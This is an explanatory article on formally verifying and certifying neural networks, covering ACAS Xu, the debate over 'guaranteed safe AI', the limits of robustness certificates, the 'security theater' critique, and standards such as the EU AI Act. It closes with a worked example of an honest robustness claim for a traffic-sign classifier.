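The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A supplier who cites either document should identify the exact requirement that a proof is meant to meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues hope that probabilities like theirs can help fill a gap in the quantitative evaluation of such systems.

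Other proposals change the system to make it easier to approve. Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the product. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, and engineers can check it by running it on every entry, whatever the network's size or design. The resulting advice is usually slightly worse. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by design. In general, a safety net is a conventional backup that limits the harm when the network is wrong, so the case for safety doesn't rest on the network alone.

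### Proposals to prove advanced AI safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to far more capable systems. In its scheme, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

ACAS Xu has all three parts on a small scale. Its world model is the equations of motion and the assumptions about sensors and intruders, its specification is to avoid near mid-air collisions, and its verifier is the backward search. For an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, the world model would have to include human bodies or markets, and somebody would have to define harm formally.

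Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, criticizes such plans in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). One objection is that they only move the problem, because their supporters still have to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time identifying concrete threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

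The objection is strong against a claim of guaranteed safety but weaker against using world models to find failures. Bak and Tran's model of flight was unrealistically simple, but it still exposed dangerous advice that millions of simulated encounters could miss.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify, and that proofs that ignore rounding in its arithmetic are irrelevant. Neither claim is true of neural networks in general. Hu and colleagues have since certified image classifiers with two billion parameters, and Murray showed how a certificate can allow for rounding. But those certificates cover only small changes to an image. No comparable proof exists for how a system behaves in the world, and the networks in the 2026 closed-loop tests had at most 1,000 neurons.

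The sharpest dispute concerns biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that machines which synthesize DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that such proofs would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson objected similarly in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which such a proof could start.

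Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. He also argues that physicists already know the basic laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers have formal models for many of their fields.

The closed-loop tests support the point about design. In one test problem, a robot is steered around an obstacle by either a network with standard training or one trained on whole sets of inputs. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2 seconds to verify the second, while JuliaReach could verify only the second. But designing the AI better doesn't provide a model of the human body. Nor do the basic laws of physics, because nobody can calculate from them what a new DNA sequence will do in a cell.

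Omohundro's approach is most convincing for software and hardware, because engineers build these systems and can describe them exactly. An untrusted AI could write a program together with a proof, and a small trusted checker could check the proof. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Machine learning will remain better at some tasks, and anyone can turn a harmless tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and taking it.

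A proof about a program's code does not cover the behaviour of a neural network that the program runs. Engineers could prove that the software running a language model never misuses its memory, but the model's answers also depend on its weights, and the same proof would hold for a model with harmful weights.

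## How papers and standards report the gap, and how to word a claim

Most people who rely on a certificate will see only a description of the proof, with words such as "safe", "guaranteed" and "certified". Researchers often use these words in narrower senses than a buyer would expect, so a description that specialists understand correctly can mislead a buyer.

### What "safety property" means

Researchers also call the property that a norm-ball certificate proves "local robustness". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* calls it a widely studied safety property, and Manino and colleagues call adversarial robustness perhaps the most famous example of one. Neither statement is about harm. "Safety property" is a technical term in formal verification, and Manino and colleagues give its usual form for a neural network f:

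x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

A safety property is a statement that whenever the input x lies in one chosen set, the output lies in another. Engineers may choose any two sets, so a statement can be a safety property even if no one's safety depends on it. An example is "For every picture within 0.1 of this photograph of a cat, the network does not answer 'teapot'."

The word "correctly" can be just as narrow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) opens with vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis, and describes verification as a proof that the network "behaves correctly" for every input in a region. Its formula requires only that the output satisfy a property ψ that somebody has to choose. Katz and colleagues proved such a property for their collision-avoidance networks, but Bak and Tran still found flights in which the networks'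 advice led to a near mid-air collision.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) offers a clearer vocabulary, with three groups of properties:

- Geometric properties, such as local robustness, depend on distances between inputs and make no use of what the inputs mean.
- Hyper-properties compare several runs or several networks. One example is that two networks always give the same answer.
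- Domain-specific properties use the meaning of the data, as when a rule for an aircraft mentions the distance to an intruder.

A norm-ball certificate for a sign classifier is geometric, so the proof that the label stays the same would still hold if someone shuffled the class names and "stop" became "speed limit 80".

Kaulen and colleagues distinguish robustness from safety when they describe the file format of the 2025 verifier competition as able to express properties ranging from adversarial robustness to safety constraints. A supplier can do the same by using "robustness" for a norm-ball certificate and "safety" only for statements about harm.

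### Threats and stated limits in eight papers

No published survey appears to have counted how often the threat in a paper's introduction matches the changes its certificates cover. Gilmer and colleagues came closest in 2018, when they concluded that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They were assessing defences in general, and certified defences have changed a great deal since.

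In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the six most studied attacks on AI systems with 271 practitioners' answers about how they use AI. All six threat models applied in practice, but research often assumed that attackers have more information than they usually do. The study did not cover certificates. This mismatch matters little for a deterministic norm-ball certificate, which holds whatever the attacker knows. It would be a bigger problem if attackers could make larger changes than the certificate covers.

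The table compares eight papers from 2025 and 2026. One of them, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), verifies groups of similar inputs together instead of one at a time.

| Paper | Use named at the start | Changes covered | A limit it states | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brau and colleagues | Self-driving vehicles, reading medical images | Norm balls, mostly ℓ2 | A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct | Main text, beside the definition |
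| De Palma | "Safety-critical applications" | ℓ∞ changes to photographs | Certified accuracy does not generally carry over to other changes | Appendix |
| Hu and colleagues | Driving, medical images, malware | ℓ2 changes to photographs | The work covers only the ℓ2 norm | Main text, among the definitions |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Autonomous systems, robotics, cybersecurity | Many properties, including robustness | Verification remains an open problem | Introduction |
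| Le and Cao | Driving, aircraft, nuclear reactors, medical devices | ℓ∞ changes to small grey pictures | Certified figures vary greatly between training runs | Title |
| *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* | Self-driving cars | ℓ∞ balls | Designers want results for all relevant inputs, not for one ball | Introduction |
| Murray | None in particular | ℓ2 changes to images and physics data | The program that issues the certificates is itself unverified | Introduction |
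| Zargarbashi and colleagues | None in particular | ℓ2 changes to images, words added to texts | The guarantee is an average over inputs | Abstract |

These eight papers are not a random sample. Seven are included for their results or arguments. The eighth, on mini-batches, came from a search that included the phrase "safety-critical", which favours papers with this kind of opening. The papers show how much practice varies, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole field.

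The opening of *LipNeXt*, by Hu and colleagues, is reasonable but can still mislead. It mentions driving, medical images and malware as uses where failures can have severe consequences, and cites a paper on certificates made for each use. These papers cover driving systems that combine several sensors, programs that outline structures in medical images, and malware classifiers. The certificates in *LipNeXt* cover small ℓ2 changes to photographs of everyday objects. They would be of little use against malware, because malware writers can add or replace whole blocks of a file as long as the program still runs.

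The restriction to the ℓ2 norm comes a page later, where a manager who reads only the introduction will miss it.

### Where a limit stands

De Palma warns more clearly than most that high certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of a fixed radius does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, or to the same changes after a strong distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ markedly from those in the tests. De Palma adds that branch and bound is too slow to check each input in real time, and that all the experiments used images.

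The warning is in the first appendix, after the references. De Palma's introduction names the ℓ∞ threat model, so specialists know the scope from the start. But a reader who stops at the conclusion will have read about safety-critical applications and not seen the warning. Adding a sentence with the warning to the introduction would fix this.

In the same appendix, De Palma writes that attacks can have social value when people use them against unethical systems. Someone might, for example, wear patterned glasses to avoid unlawful surveillance. A provably robust system would remove that defence, and De Palma suggests targeted regulation as a remedy.

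In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues put their main caution right after the definition of a certificate. They also describe certificates that turned out to be false. Tobler et al. found flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a kind of Lipschitz-bounded network. In one demonstration, a model had certificates for 98.42% of the handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

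The tutorial explains a more general weakness behind such errors. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. Suppose the margin is 0.6 and the true constant is 2, so the certified radius should be 0.3. If the program stops early with an estimate of 1.5, it reports a radius of 0.4, which no proof supports.

Brau and colleagues extend this concern to Hu and colleagues' *LipNeXt*, which uses low-precision arithmetic to save time, so its Lipschitz constant depends on rounding throughout the process. Hu and colleagues treat errors in their matrices as a problem for stable training, and correct them once in each pass through the training data. If an error left each of 32 layers with a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the product would be 1.37, and the guaranteed radius would be 27% smaller than the reported one. The real error may be far smaller. But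 Hu and colleagues reject randomized smoothing for security-critical uses because guarantees there "must be absolute". By that standard, they would also need to bound their own rounding errors.

Zargarbashi and colleagues do the best job of putting their main limitation where readers will see it. The abstract states that the guarantee is only an average. The captions of the main result tables repeat this, so anyone who copies a table and its caption into a slide also copies the warning. A paragraph headed "Fundamental limitations" lists the conditions for the guarantee, including that the attacker must not control which clean inputs the system receives.

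Murray describes a trust boundary between what the proof establishes and what a user has to take on trust. The machine-checked theory relies on a few standard facts about matrix norms, listed in an appendix. It leaves out activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh because computing them involves rounding that the theory doesn't cover. A buyer can check a product against such a list item by item.

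In their introduction, Kaulen and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification and reliability in safety-critical applications. This doesn't contradict De Palma's warning, because "essential" means necessary, and De Palma denies that a certificate is sufficient. In the next paragraph, they also say that neural network verification remains an open problem. "Essential" may still be too strong for some systems, since a conventional backup can keep a system safe even if nobody has verified the network.

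### The "security theater" argument

*Position* argues that today's certified guarantees "may provide more security theater than actual security", where security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Its argument starts with the word "certification", which suggests an absolute improvement. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection. But the certificate covers only certain kinds of change to the input, so an attacker can use another kind and meet less resistance than before.

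Suppose a company faces 100 attacks a year, and five of them use changes small enough for the certificate to cover. Human reviewers stop 60% of each kind of attack.

| Protection | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 40 |
| Certificate and reviewers | 38 |
| Certificate only | 95 |

In this example, the certificate helps slightly if the company keeps its reviewers. If the company dismisses them because the model is "certified", successful attacks more than double, and that decision causes all the harm.

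*Position* answers two objections. The first is that any improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. *Position* accepts this, but replies that describing certificates as guarantees is likely to make developers complacent and lead users to neglect other defences. This reply depends on a prediction about behaviour, which in the example is that the company will move from the second row to the third.

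The second objection is that researchers are not responsible for such expectations, because certificates are still tools for technical users and clearer presentation can come later. *Position* replies that technical users also need to understand the limits, and that people without technical training may overestimate a certificate if nobody explains its scope. This reply is stronger because researchers already write for outsiders when they open a paper with examples about cars and hospitals, so it is fair to expect them to explain the scope to the same readers.

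Certificates also give a buyer something to check, an advantage underrated in the theater argument. The buyer can compare a certificate's norm and radius with a photograph of a sticker, but can't do this when a supplier says only that a product "resists attacks". The full statement of a certificate may therefore be a remedy for security theater if the supplier publishes it.

*Position* points out that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because anywhere from none to all of the other samples can lie within that distance, depending on the dataset. A supplier can give the radius context by reporting the distance between the closest test pictures with different labels, and by showing a few changes of exactly the certified size.

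### How people read "guarantee"

For evidence about users, *Position* uses research on differential privacy, a method that adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Like a neural network certificate, it comes with a mathematical guarantee, whose strength depends on a number that most users never see. More privacy makes the data less useful, which can tempt a company to hide the details and use the guarantee as advertising. *Position* cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, as examples of research into how people's expectations of privacy affect their habits and how explanations affect their confidence.

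The comparison is useful, but it can't settle the question for certificates, because a person deciding whether to share data is in a different position from an engineer choosing a component or an official approving one. The notation is also easy to misread. Both fields call their main parameter ε, but a smaller ε means stronger protection in differential privacy, while a larger ε means a stronger robustness certificate.

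No study appears to have directly tested how people understand robustness certificates. *Position* reports no such test and calls for research on how the wording affects users' expectations.

A fairly simple experiment could test the theater argument. Researchers could show one group of buyers the words "certified robust" and another the full statement for the same product, then ask both groups whether the certificate covers faint noise, fog and stickers, and whether they would still pay for a second safeguard. If the first group more often wrongly included stickers and gave up the safeguard, that would support the argument. If both groups answered alike, wording would matter less than *Position* suggests. Until somebody runs such a test, the argument remains a plausible prediction.

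### Standards and law

*Position* mentions two frameworks, ISO/IEC 27001:2022 for information security and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Both treat managing AI systems as continuous work that has to consider many kinds of risk, so a certificate computed once before release can be only one record in that process. *Position* also suggests that smaller organisations may be able to satisfy an audit simply by recording their certificates. That could itself become theater if the auditor doesn't ask what the certificates cover.

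Three other documents deal more directly with robustness:

- ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. Following it shows that engineers used a recognised method. Whether the radius suits the threat is a separate question.
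- NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in 2025, is voluntary guidance on terms, attacks and defences. It discusses randomized smoothing and formal verification as defences against altered inputs, and names cost and poor scaling among the limits of formal verification.
- Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. It doesn't ask for a formal proof, and it doesn't say that a proof would be enough.

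The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a supplier should check which date applies to its type of product. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules. A maker of sign classifiers that advertises "compliance with Article 15" may therefore be citing the wrong law.

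Research papers can be vague about this too. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* says that guaranteeing safety in uses such as self-driving cars is imperative in light of recent European regulations on AI. It cites a European Commission document from 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a company advertises that "our sign classifier is provably safe against attacks". Each part of the sentence hides a choice that the company should state:

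| Words in the claim | What the company should state |
|---|---|
| "Our sign classifier" | The version of the network, and the test images |
| "provably" | The share of images with a proof, the confidence, and the arithmetic that the proof covers |
| "safe" | The property, which here is that the network keeps the correct label |
| "against attacks" | The norm, the radius, and the threats that the proof leaves out |

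The company should state the confidence even if a tool reports a property as "verified", because the guarantee may be only probabilistic. NNV, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, includes a method for larger networks that gives only this weaker kind of guarantee.

Some threats also take more than one number to describe. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that certificates against poisoned training data typically report a single radius, although the amount of one kind of change a model tolerates can depend on the amount of another. It therefore describes the whole region of attacks that a model withstands. Suppose a model withstands 100 poisoned examples if the changes are slight, but only ten if they are large. A supplier who advertised protection against "up to 100 poisoned examples and large changes" would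 be falsely claiming that the model withstands both at once.

With invented figures, an honest version of the claim could read:

> SignNet 4.2 gave the correct label to 4,600 of 5,000 test images (92%). For 3,100 of the 5,000 (62%), we also proved that it keeps the correct label after any change to the pixel values with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of at most 0.141, where 0 is black and 1 is white. We have no such proof for the other 38%. We chose the test images at random from signs that our cameras recorded in Germany between March and September 2026, using one 64-by-64-pixel picture per sign. We are 95% confident that we could prove the same for at least 60% of signs recorded in the same way. The proof covers the single-precision program that runs in the car, including its rounding errors. It does not cover stickers, dirt, fog, changes of lighting or viewpoint, or tampering with the training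 data or the software. The car does not compute certificates while driving. We assume that the camera software finds and crops the sign correctly, and that the car runs the certified weights without modification. We have not shown that the car stays safe when the label is wrong, which requires a separate assessment of the map, the planning software and the brakes.

The 60% comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a sampling error of 1.7 percentage points with 5,000 images. The inequality requires independent images, so the company uses one picture per sign and not every frame of a drive. The proof in this example is deterministic, so the 95% confidence level applies only to the choice of images. With randomized smoothing, the company would have to add the chance that an individual certificate is false.

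Few buyers will know how large a change of 0.141 is, so the company should add an example. Brightening the whole of one of these pictures by a single 8-bit step is a change of 0.43, which is outside the guarantee.

The company also has to say when the claim expires. Retraining the network or converting it to 8-bit numbers requires new proofs. The company needs new test images if it changes the camera or starts selling the car in a country with different signs, because the old images no longer represent what the car records.

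An advertisement has no room for four paragraphs, but it can accurately say, "We have proved that the network labels 62% of our test images correctly even after any very faint change to the pixels. This does not cover stickers, dirt or weather." The company should print the address of the full statement beside this text. To make a claim about stickers, it needs a patch certificate or tests on real signs, and should report those results separately.
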